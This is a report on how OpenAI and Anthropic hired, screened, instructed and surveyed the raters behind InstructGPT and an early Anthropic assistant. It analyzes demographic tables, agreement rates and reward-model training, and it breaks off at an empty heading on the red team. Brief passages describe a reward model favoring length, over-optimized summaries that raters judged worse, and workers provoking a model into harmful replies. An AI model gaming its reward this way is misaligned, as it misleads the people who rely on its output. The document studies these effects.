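# Who rated the answers: how OpenAI and Anthropic chose the people behind InstructGPT and the first Anthropic assistant

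## How ratings shape a model, and how raters were hired before 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text from a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. Predicting text is different from answering a question well, so developers add another stage of training, in which they pay people to judge the model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what those people liked. OpenAI calls these people labelers and Anthropic calls them crowdworkers. This report calls both raters.

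In 2022, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, each published a paper on an assistant it had trained this way. OpenAI's was InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows written instructions. Anthropic's was a forerunner of Claude. Each company appended a short description of its raters. These descriptions matter because the training uses the ratings to measure how good an answer is. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

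### From one comparison to a model's behavior

RLHF has three steps. First, raters supply examples and judgments. For InstructGPT, they wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they also ranked four to nine machine-written answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, which are judgments that one answer is better than another. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

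Second, the developers train a reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) on the comparisons. This is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises the number for answers that raters chose and lowers it for answers they didn't choose. Third, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher.

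An earlier OpenAI project shows where a rater's judgment comes in. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts in a sentence or two. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worries that she will break down while trying on dresses, because her mother left when she was 14, and that this will offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A reports doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to cry and give offense. A covers more of the post, but the woman never wrote that she doubted whether to try on dresses. B is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four raters picked A and three picked B.

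The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a hard case. They normally collected one label per comparison, not seven, so that they could cover more comparisons. If only one rater had judged this pair, the dataset would have recorded either A or B as the better summary, depending on who that rater was.

The reward model learns from the label through a short formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two summaries, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the rater chose A, training reduces the loss, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). When the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. When A leads by one point, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Training on this single vote for A therefore pushes the scores apart, even after the gap passes 0.29. Training on all seven votes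 would have moved the gap toward 0.29, which corresponds to the actual 57% majority for A.

The reward model uses the same parameters to score every summary, so an adjustment in favor of A also raises the scores of similar summaries, perhaps ones that trade a little accuracy for coverage, on posts that no rater has read. One comparison changes the scores very little, but a consistent preference across thousands of them adds up. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning on a million summaries scored only by the reward model. The 31,000 prompts in the last stage of InstructGPT's training had no human labels.

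The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters. On news articles, which had played no part in its training, the larger reward model of 2020 agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). But it favored length. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. Pushing a model too hard toward high scores eventually made its summaries worse in the raters' eyes, even as the predicted quality stayed high. To limit this, both OpenAI projects subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The full reward is

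R = r − β log(π/π₀),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model can predict the choices of people it never learned from. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, slightly below the 72.4% for labelers whose comparisons were in the training data. But OpenAI had hired all five groups, so the test doesn't show how well the reward model would predict the choices of people OpenAI would not have hired.

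### Upwork, Scale AI and Mechanical Turk

The two companies found raters through three main channels, which differ most visibly in how they pay.

Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers directly. Upwork's *Decide between hourly and fixed-price contract* explains that under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time in an app and the client pays a weekly bill, at a rate of at least $3 an hour. Under a fixed-price contract, the client and freelancer agree on milestones, the client deposits the money with Upwork in advance, and Upwork releases it when the client approves the work. The choice matters for rating because a rater paid by the hour loses no pay by reading an answer twice.

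Scale AI recruits people to label data and sells the labeled data to technology companies. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, classes it as a crowdwork platform, where large pools of online workers are paid per project or per task. One of its worker sites is Remotasks. *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (Tan and Cabato, 2023), a Washington Post investigation in the Philippines, reported that Remotasks workers were supposed to be paid after finishing a job but were sometimes paid late or not at all. In an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scale AI creating race to the bottom*, a former staff member said that rates on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent around 2021. OpenAI has been a Scale client, but these figures are a poor guide to what its raters earned, because the labelers in its two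 papers were a small group in regular contact with researchers.

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an open marketplace for small online tasks. It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman (2026) in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman, who relied on it for full-time work, describes the pay as typically low. Amazon shut the marketplace permanently on September 30, 2026. A client, or "requester", posted a task and set the reward. Amazon added a fee of 20%, and a further 20% on tasks with ten or more assignments, according to its *Pricing* page. Workers earned the reward only if the requester approved their answer, which could take up to 30 days under Amazon's *FAQs*. A requester who thought an answer was wrong could reject it and pay nothing.

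To help requesters choose among so many workers, Amazon offered a "Masters" qualification for those with a long record of approved work across many kinds of task and many requesters. Workers could not apply for it; Amazon's statistical models assigned it based on approval rates, time on the site and variety of work, and withdrew it if performance fell. Amazon never published the exact rule. *Selecting worker requirements*, a guide from CloudResearch, a company that recruits participants for online studies, notes that most workers lacked the status and that requesters paid an extra 5% to reach those who had it. Masters status was evidence that earlier clients had been satisfied, but it did not show a worker's age, education or politics, or how well the worker could judge a chatbot's answer to a delicate question. Anthropic used Masters status when it recruited its crowdworkers.

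### OpenAI's summarization raters in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues took care over hiring because an earlier OpenAI project had trained a model whose summaries pleased its labelers but seemed fairly poor to its researchers. They recruited and trained their own labelers, and built their own rating website instead of using a service such as Mechanical Turk.

The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance. How well the summary represents the post came first, and accuracy came third. A rater who chose Summary A in the wedding example may have been following that order.

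The larger group came from Upwork and from two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers received paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. It paid them by the hour, not by the comparison, which reduced the pressure to rush, though the speed requirement still created some.

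The researchers monitored labelers throughout the project. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the original. They then recorded their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed from others. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional one-to-one video calls. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

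The main measure was the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people pick the same output. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. On the subset that the researchers had labeled most heavily, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). So the labelers matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another. On comparisons that the researchers had discussed among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of what looks like skill at this task is therefore probably a shared convention that people learn by talking to those who already hold it. A hiring rule based on agreement with researchers favors applicants who think like the researchers or quickly learn to.

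It is also unclear how much the rule improved the model. The reward model did not get better when the team left out data from labelers with lower agreement rates. But everyone in that test had already passed the entry threshold, so the result does not show that the threshold was useless.

The team then gave its labelers an optional, anonymous survey about themselves and made clear that the answers would not affect hiring or firing. Twenty-one people took part. The paper's acknowledgments list 36 contractors by name, so the respondents made up at most 58% of the people whose work went into the data.

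| Question | Largest groups among respondents |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female 61.9%, male 38.1% |
| Ethnicity | White 42.9%, Southeast Asian 23.8% |
| Nationality | American 45%, Filipino 30% |
| Age | 20–29 42.9%, 30–39 23.8%, 40–49 23.8% |
| Education | Undergraduate degree 57.1%, master's degree 23.3% |

Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their labelers spanned a range of backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American". Nine of the 21 respondents were White. The nationality figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that one person skipped the question and that nine of the remaining 20 were American. These were the largest racial and national groups, but neither was a majority. With so few respondents, replacing two or three of them would have changed the table noticeably.

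The researchers said they published it for transparency, which reflected a concern about later projects. They argued that if developers extend human feedback to tasks on which people disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect. They added that researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard for such tasks. This conflicts with a hiring process that screened for agreement with researchers, which they defended by saying that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward. That defense is weaker for a general assistant such as InstructGPT, whose users could ask about almost anything. OpenAI required InstructGPT's labelers to pass a different kind of test.

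### Whom the company invited, whom it kept, and who did the work

A demographic table runs together three matters that are worth asking about separately.

Who became a rater depended partly on whom the company invited. In 2020, the possible raters were people already signed up with Upwork, Scale or Lionbridge who could read Reddit posts in English. The share of Filipinos in the survey probably has more to do with where such firms recruit than with any decision at OpenAI.

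The company also chose which labelers to keep, using a threshold for speed and agreement. Stiennon and colleagues surveyed labelers who had passed training but published no comparable figures for applicants who fell short, so nobody can tell whether the threshold changed the mix of people.

A survey counts each labeler once, while a reward model learns from every comparison a labeler makes. If three people in a pool of 20 supply half the comparisons, the other 17 account for most of the survey results but only half of the influence on the model. The OpenAI team knew how much each labeler had produced, because it weighted its overall estimate of agreement by volume. It could not weight nationality or age the same way, because the survey was anonymous and its answers could not be matched to each labeler's work.

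## OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers: the screening test and the survey of 19 people

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Little of their work resembled the 2020 summarization project. Summaries made up 4.2% of the customer requests in the comparison data, while open-ended writing, such as stories and advertisements, made up 45.6%. Some requests involved sex, violence or politics. A labeler who could pick the more accurate summary might still overlook an insult, so OpenAI screened candidates for their handling of sensitive text as well as for agreement with its researchers.

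### The four selection criteria

Ouyang and colleagues began with a pool of candidates, whose size they did not publish, and assessed each one in four ways:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers in a test set were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same set themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality. The researchers compared these rankings with their own.
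3. Candidates wrote answers to a small set of prompts that called for tact. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
4. Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on sensitivity, 75% agreement on rankings and an average grade of 6 out of 7, but no cutoff for the question about cultural groups. They wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive material about many kinds of people. For legal reasons they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates what they felt able to judge. Because those answers were subjective, the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using an anonymized version of the results.

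Three of the four criteria rewarded candidates for matching the researchers' judgment. In the flagging and ranking tests, the researchers' labels were the answer key. The writing test left more room, since a candidate could earn a 7 for something no researcher had thought of, but only if the researchers liked it. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, a critical study of InstructGPT, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) noted that this hiring process closely resembles the training that followed, in which the labelers scored the model.

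It is hard to tell how demanding the 75% cutoffs were. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so a candidate who reached 75% on rankings may have agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with one another. The flagging test could have been much easier. If a quarter of its items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75%. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the proportion of sensitive items or the number of candidates who missed the cutoffs.

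Screening this way makes sense because some disagreement is carelessness, and a labeler who doesn't notice a slur trains the reward model to overlook it. But the same cutoff can remove a careful person who disagrees with the researchers about whether a political joke is offensive. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue from the philosophy of science that a model's answers can be balanced even if no single evaluator is, because people with different viewpoints correct one another's blind spots. OpenAI's question about cultural groups fits that idea, since the researchers used it to assemble a team with wide coverage. The agreement cutoffs work against it, because each labeler had to meet them individually.

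### Instructions, a chat room and a change of priority

The researchers kept shaping the labelers' judgments after hiring them. They trained new labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), adds that researchers gave feedback on specific examples and talked with labelers informally.

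The written instructions settled many questions on which labelers might have disagreed. They defined a helpful answer as one that uses clear language, doesn't ramble and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. In borderline cases, labelers were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This rule is sensible for a commercial product, but it favors a certain kind of politeness. Someone who wanted a blunt critic or a partisan debater might prefer a different answer.

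One instruction to labelers may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several factors and possibilities, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may have applied the rule too generously, and the reward model then learned to give hedged answers higher scores. The researchers did not test this by training a second model under different instructions, and they called for more study of how instructions affect labelers' choices.

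The researchers also changed the instructions between training and evaluation. While labelers were producing training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. Labelers could still rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

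Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a disabled coworker, and one answer supplies the joke while the other declines. A labeler would probably prefer the joke under the training rule and the refusal under the evaluation rule, even if their own values stayed the same. A comparison therefore reflects both the labeler and the rule they were applying, but a demographic survey can describe only the labeler.

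Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model to refuse raised design problems that they left for later. Different applications carry different risks, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed the user's instruction in most cases even when doing so could cause harm, and they counted this among its main weaknesses. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

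### The 19 people who answered the survey

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, as it had done for the summarization project, and 19 people responded. Ouyang and colleagues published only percentages, but with so few respondents, the number of people behind each percentage can be worked out. Most of the percentages fit 19 answers, but those for gender and nationality fit 18, which suggests that one person skipped each of those questions.

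| Question | Answers | Published share, with number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 18 | Male 50.0% (9), female 44.4% (8), nonbinary or other 5.6% (1) |
| Ethnicity | 19 | Southeast Asian 52.6% (10), White 31.6% (6), Latinx 15.8% (3), Black 10.5% (2), East Asian 5.3% (1), Middle Eastern 0%, Indigenous 0% |
| Nationality | 18 | Filipino 22% (4), Bangladeshi 22% (4), American 17% (3); Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each (1 each) |
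| Age | 19 | 18–24 26.3% (5), 25–34 47.4% (9), 35–44 10.5% (2), 45–54 10.5% (2), 55–64 5.3% (1), 65 or over 0% |
| Highest education | 19 | Less than high school 0%, high school 10.5% (2), undergraduate degree 52.6% (10), master's degree 36.8% (7), doctorate 0% |

The ethnicity figures add up to 22 answers from 19 people, so some respondents chose more than one ethnicity. The nationality table lists one person out of 18 as 5%, rather than 5.6%.

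The respondents were mostly young and well educated. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree, and the other two had stopped at high school. Their nationalities varied more, and the largest national groups had four people each.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their labelers mostly came from "the US or Southeast Asia", but the nationality figures don't support this. Three Americans and four Filipinos make seven people out of 18, or 39%. They reach a majority only with the four Bangladeshis, and Bangladesh is in South Asia. The ethnicity list may explain the error. It had no South Asian option, and ten people chose "Southeast Asian", though only four respondents were Filipino. Probably some or all of the Bangladeshis, and perhaps the Indian respondent, picked the nearest available label. Readers cannot confirm this, because Ouyang and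 colleagues did not publish each anonymous respondent's ethnicity and nationality together.

The nationality figures cover only 18 of the roughly 40 labelers. Four of those 18 were Filipino. If the team had exactly 40 members, the true Filipino share could be anywhere from 10% (4 of 40), if none of the other 22 was Filipino, to 65% (26 of 40), if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely but consistent with the survey.

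If we assume the 18 were a random draw from the 40, a standard 95% interval narrows that range to between 10% and 40%, which is still too wide to tell whether Filipinos were a small minority or the largest group by far. The assumption is also doubtful because the survey was voluntary. Labelers who had left the project, disliked it or worried about privacy may have been less likely to answer, and nobody knows how those reasons varied by country.

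Later writers have sometimes treated the respondents as the whole workforce. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi and puts the two groups at 50% of all its crowd workers. The survey covered one project, and eight of 18 respondents (44%) were from these groups. OpenAI later employed many more raters, whom the survey did not cover.

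### What the respondents thought of the work

OpenAI surveyed labelers about their satisfaction at the same time and again received 19 responses. None of the respondents strongly disagreed with any statement.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made clear what to do | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
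| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, glad to have done the task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These are good results, and the mixed answers about repetition suggest that respondents weren't just agreeing with everything. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that labelers appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were. But the survey came from the client who paid the labelers, and about half the team didn't answer. Dissatisfied labelers had less reason to fill in a voluntary form, and some may already have quit.

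The survey answers about pay are especially hard to interpret without the hourly rate. On a checklist required by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included the estimated hourly wage, and pointed to the satisfaction survey instead. TechSpot later reported that Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, one of the labelers they thank by name, earned "$15 per hour and up" as an OpenAI contractor and that the work had helped him out of homelessness. That rate may not be what InstructGPT's labelers earned. Whether a wage seems fair also depends on a worker's alternatives, which differ between Kansas City and Dhaka.

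### Testing the model on other labelers

A model trained on 40 people's choices might learn their quirks rather than preferences that other people share. To check this, OpenAI hired held-out labelers from the same two vendors. It did not give them the screening test or train on their judgments. When they compared answers from the various models, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

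The unscreened labelers liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened ones did, which suggests that its appeal wasn't limited to people who think like OpenAI's researchers. But the comparison was easy. Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, partly because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of other story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. People with very different values would make the same choice there, so the preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is little evidence of how they would choose between two competent answers about abortion or religion.

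Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) and held-out labelers 77.3% (±1.3 points). The training labelers agreed less often even though OpenAI had selected them partly for agreement with its researchers and hadn't screened the held-out group. Ouyang and colleagues did not explain the gap. It may have nothing to do with the people, if the held-out labelers judged a different set of answers with more obvious winners. Either way, the figures are not evidence that screening made labelers more consistent with one another.

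The second test was the five-fold experiment, in which reward models trained on four groups of labelers were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the fifth group's preferences than those of the groups they were trained on. (An appendix swaps the two accuracy figures, almost certainly by mistake, since a model should do better on the labelers it was trained on.) So the reward models were learning mostly preferences that the labelers shared.

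Training a reward model on four of the groups and testing it on the fifth cannot show whether the public shares a preference common to all five. Everyone in the five groups had signed up with the same vendors, passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. Suppose the instructions had led all of them to prefer long, cautious answers, while half the public prefers short, direct ones. A reward model trained on any four groups would still predict the fifth group's preferences well, and its accuracy would be just as high if the whole public shared the labelers' taste.

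The held-out labelers provide somewhat broader evidence because they had skipped the screening. Still, they came from the same vendors, and presumably could read English well and wanted online contract work. To learn whether the results hold for the public, OpenAI would have needed to ask about contested questions and use raters who differed from its own in ways that might matter, such as older people, people without degrees or people who would never take such a job. Ouyang and colleagues limited the five-fold result to labelers "drawn from the same set", and said that broader groups, and prompts on which people disagree, needed more work.

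### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues discussed who had influenced the model's behavior, in a section they moved to an appendix for the conference version. The influences they named included the labelers, whose preferences depended on their instructions, on who gave the instructions and on the fact that they were doing a paid job. They also named themselves, and through them OpenAI, because they wrote the instructions and ruled on difficult cases. Customers had an influence through their prompts, which made up 26,584 of the roughly 33,000 used to train the reward model, though labelers had written most of the prompts in the smaller set of demonstrations.

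The customers were an unusual group as well. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the group leaned toward people with connections to the company. A customer who builds an app may also want something different from what the app's users want. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a business that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

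OpenAI's researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They said they aimed only to show that the technique could align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application. They also thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone's preferences. OpenAI said in its announcement that InstructGPT was biased toward the cultural values of English-speaking people.

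OpenAI kept the team to about 40 contractors, who did the task full-time, so that researchers could talk with them often and in detail. A larger pool would have brought in more kinds of people, but researchers would have had less time for each, and the labelers might have understood the instructions less well. A small team also gives each person more influence. If the work was evenly divided, each labeler supplied about 2.5% of the judgments.

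To save money, OpenAI also had just one labeler judge most comparisons, which hides a good deal of disagreement. An agreement rate of 72.6% could arise in very different ways, and one label per comparison isn't enough to tell them apart. Every comparison might have a favorite that 84% of labelers would choose, in which case a single model could satisfy most labelers on nearly every prompt. Or labelers might be unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%, in which case more than half the prompts would have no answer that a majority preferred.

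Ouyang and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested collecting several labels for some examples to find where labelers disagree. They doubted that models should always follow the average preference. When a text mainly affects a minority group, they thought developers might want to give more weight to that group's labelers. They also suggested models that could adopt the preferences of different communities, but warned that such models could still affect people outside the community that chose them. OpenAI said in January 2022 that it was already studying disagreements among labelers for this purpose. That research needs comparisons judged by several people and some record of which community each person belongs to. InstructGPT's training data contained few such comparisons, and because the survey was anonymous, it could not show which community each labeler belonged to.

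## Anthropic's crowdworkers: chosen for their writing, and surveyed in two groups

Anthropic chose its crowdworkers after they had started the task, whereas OpenAI tested its labelers before using their work. Anthropic opened the task to a large group, identified the people who did the most, and then read what they had written. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic chose the workers and includes a demographic survey of them in an appendix.

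Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the questions as well as judging the answers, whereas OpenAI's customers had written most of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. Each crowdworker held a written conversation with the model and could ask for help with anything that involved only text. At each turn the model gave two responses, and the worker picked the better one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the red-teaming version, the worker tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and picked the more harmful response.

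### Selection by output, then by prose

Anthropic first invited Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held the site's Masters qualification. The researchers had also tried the site's general and international workers but judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

Roughly 20 of the invited workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated only these people, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well became "select" workers, whom Anthropic kept for the rest of the project. It added people from Upwork after a similarly light check, and banned a few Mechanical Turk workers for very poor data. The select group had around 30 members, about half from each site.

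So Anthropic first filtered workers by volume, and a thoughtful worker who held only a few conversations a week would probably never have been reviewed. The 20 had also produced most of the data before anyone assessed them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the pool changed during the project and that its quality probably improved.

### Why Anthropic did not screen for agreement

Bai and colleagues chose workers for their writing, whereas OpenAI filtered them by how often they agreed with researchers. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well, and writing was easier to check. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as good value as a smaller, more thoroughly validated one.

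Anthropic tried having workers review one another's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two responses in a more sophisticated conversation, so an agreement cutoff could have removed some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep.

One result counts against the researchers' guess that good writers would also be good judges. They found poor agreement between how well workers scored as reviewers and how much the researchers admired their conversations. This is weak evidence, though, because the reviewing scores were noisy.

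Afterward, the researchers compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with OpenAI's two projects; the summarization labelers of 2020 had agreed with their researchers 77% of the time. A researcher and a worker would agree 63% of the time if they always agreed on 26% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest. To reach 77%, they would have to always agree on 54% of comparisons.

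The 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, so chance could move it by five points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their preference model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But they had already dropped comparisons where a worker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier.

The training worked despite the low agreement. In the last stage of its training, the largest preference model learned only from crowdworkers' comparisons, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, so a model can agree with the researchers more often than a typical worker does.

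Mistakes that most workers share do not cancel out. On a test that Anthropic researchers had written earlier, the preference model chose the answer they considered better 86% of the time, but its most confident errors all concerned honesty. One question asked how US presidential elections work. One answer was a fluent explanation that wrongly put the total number of electors at 270, and the other admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The model strongly preferred the first. Bai and colleagues thought the human-written style of the test answers might have confused the model. It may also have learned this preference from the workers, who often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

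### How much the workers decided for themselves

Bai and colleagues said they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The workers had no scoring guide like OpenAI's, but they were less free than this description suggests.

For the helpfulness task, Anthropic linked to a page of detailed instructions. The assistant was to help as a friend or an expert would, stay polite and friendly, and never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior. It was to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In one of the page's examples, a user with a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. Workers were not to reward a reply that made up a statistic about multi-pet households, or one that claimed the assistant had a son called Cody who was good with animals. The recommended reply suggested introducing the pets slowly,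 giving each a safe place, and getting professional help if serious problems arose.

Select workers received more guidance than this. They talked with the researchers daily on Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, the researchers sent them a message with ideas for more advanced conversations, which included some reasonable preferences of their own. The researchers encouraged workers to ask nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, because Anthropic wanted the model to learn to contradict the user. They also suggested treating factual errors as a kind of harm.

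Workers had more discretion in red-teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a companion paper from Anthropic, left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They told workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and let them decide which response was worse. The workers who mostly did this task were also the ones outside the Slack group. Workers therefore had the least guidance on the question where their values were most likely to matter.

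### The two surveys

Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous demographic survey, which 28 select workers and 115 general workers answered. Each person seems to have given one answer per question.

| Question | General workers (115) | Select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female 52.2% (60), male 47.0% (54), nonbinary 0.9% (1) | Male 53.6% (15), female 46.4% (13) |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual 81.7% (94), bisexual 12.2% (14), gay or lesbian 4.3% (5), unsure 0.9% (1), other 0.9% (1) | Heterosexual 89.3% (25), gay or lesbian 7.1% (2), unsure 3.6% (1) |
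| Age | 18–24 0%, 25–34 25.2% (29), 35–44 33.9% (39), 45–54 23.5% (27), 55–64 13.9% (16), 65 or over 1.7% (2), declined 1.7% (2) | 18–24 7.1% (2), 25–34 39.3% (11), 35–44 42.9% (12), 45–54 10.7% (3), 55 or over 0% |
| Ethnicity | White 81.7% (94), Black 8.7% (10), Asian 2.6% (3), American Indian or Alaska Native 1.7% (2), Hispanic 0.9% (1), Middle Eastern or North African 0.9% (1), Pacific Islander 0.9% (1), other 1.7% (2), declined 0.9% (1) | White 67.9% (19), Asian 10.7% (3), Black 3.6% (1), Hispanic 3.6% (1), other 14.3% (4) |
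| Education | High school or some college 34.8% (40), college degree 53.9% (62), graduate degree 10.4% (12), other 0.9% (1) | High school or some college 17.9% (5), college degree 57.1% (16), graduate degree 14.3% (4), other 3.6% (1), declined 7.1% (2) |
| Disability | None 92.2% (106), mobility 3.5% (4), vision 0.9% (1), cognitive 0.9% (1), self-care 0.9% (1) | None 89.3% (25), hearing 3.6% (1), vision 3.6% (1), mobility 3.6% (1) |

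The select workers were younger than the general workers. Three of the 28 were 45 or older, compared with 45 of the 115 general workers. A smaller share of the select workers were White and a larger share had a degree, though each person in a group of 28 accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

Response rates matter more here than the size of the groups. The select group had around 30 members, so its 28 responses cover nearly all of it. That is much better coverage than OpenAI's survey, which reached about half of its labelers. The general workers' survey is weaker, because Ganguli and colleagues printed the same 115 responses and described them as coming from a red team of 324, so about two-thirds of the team did not answer.

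### Whose comparisons trained the model

The workers in the two columns did different work. Anthropic regularly gave the select workers its high-priority tasks, and less regularly gave the general workers tasks that were mainly red-teaming. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. All but 2,000 of the red-teaming comparisons came from the first stage of data collection. They did not break these totals down by group, but the select workers probably had much more influence on what the model learned to treat as helpful, and the general workers mainly influenced what it learned to treat as harmful.

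The select group included similar numbers of people from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. An average Mechanical Turk worker in the group therefore contributed four to six times as many comparisons as an average Upwork worker. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks, and because Anthropic paid them by the task, they had a reason to finish conversations quickly.

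The effect on the demographic figures could be large. Of the 28 respondents, 19 (68%) were White. Suppose that 14 respondents came from each site, that workers from the same site did equal work, and that Mechanical Turk supplied 82.5% of the comparisons. If all 14 Mechanical Turk workers were White, White workers supplied 89% of the comparisons. If all 14 Upwork workers were White, White workers supplied 47%. The published results fit both cases because Anthropic did not break them down by site.

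### The red team of 324

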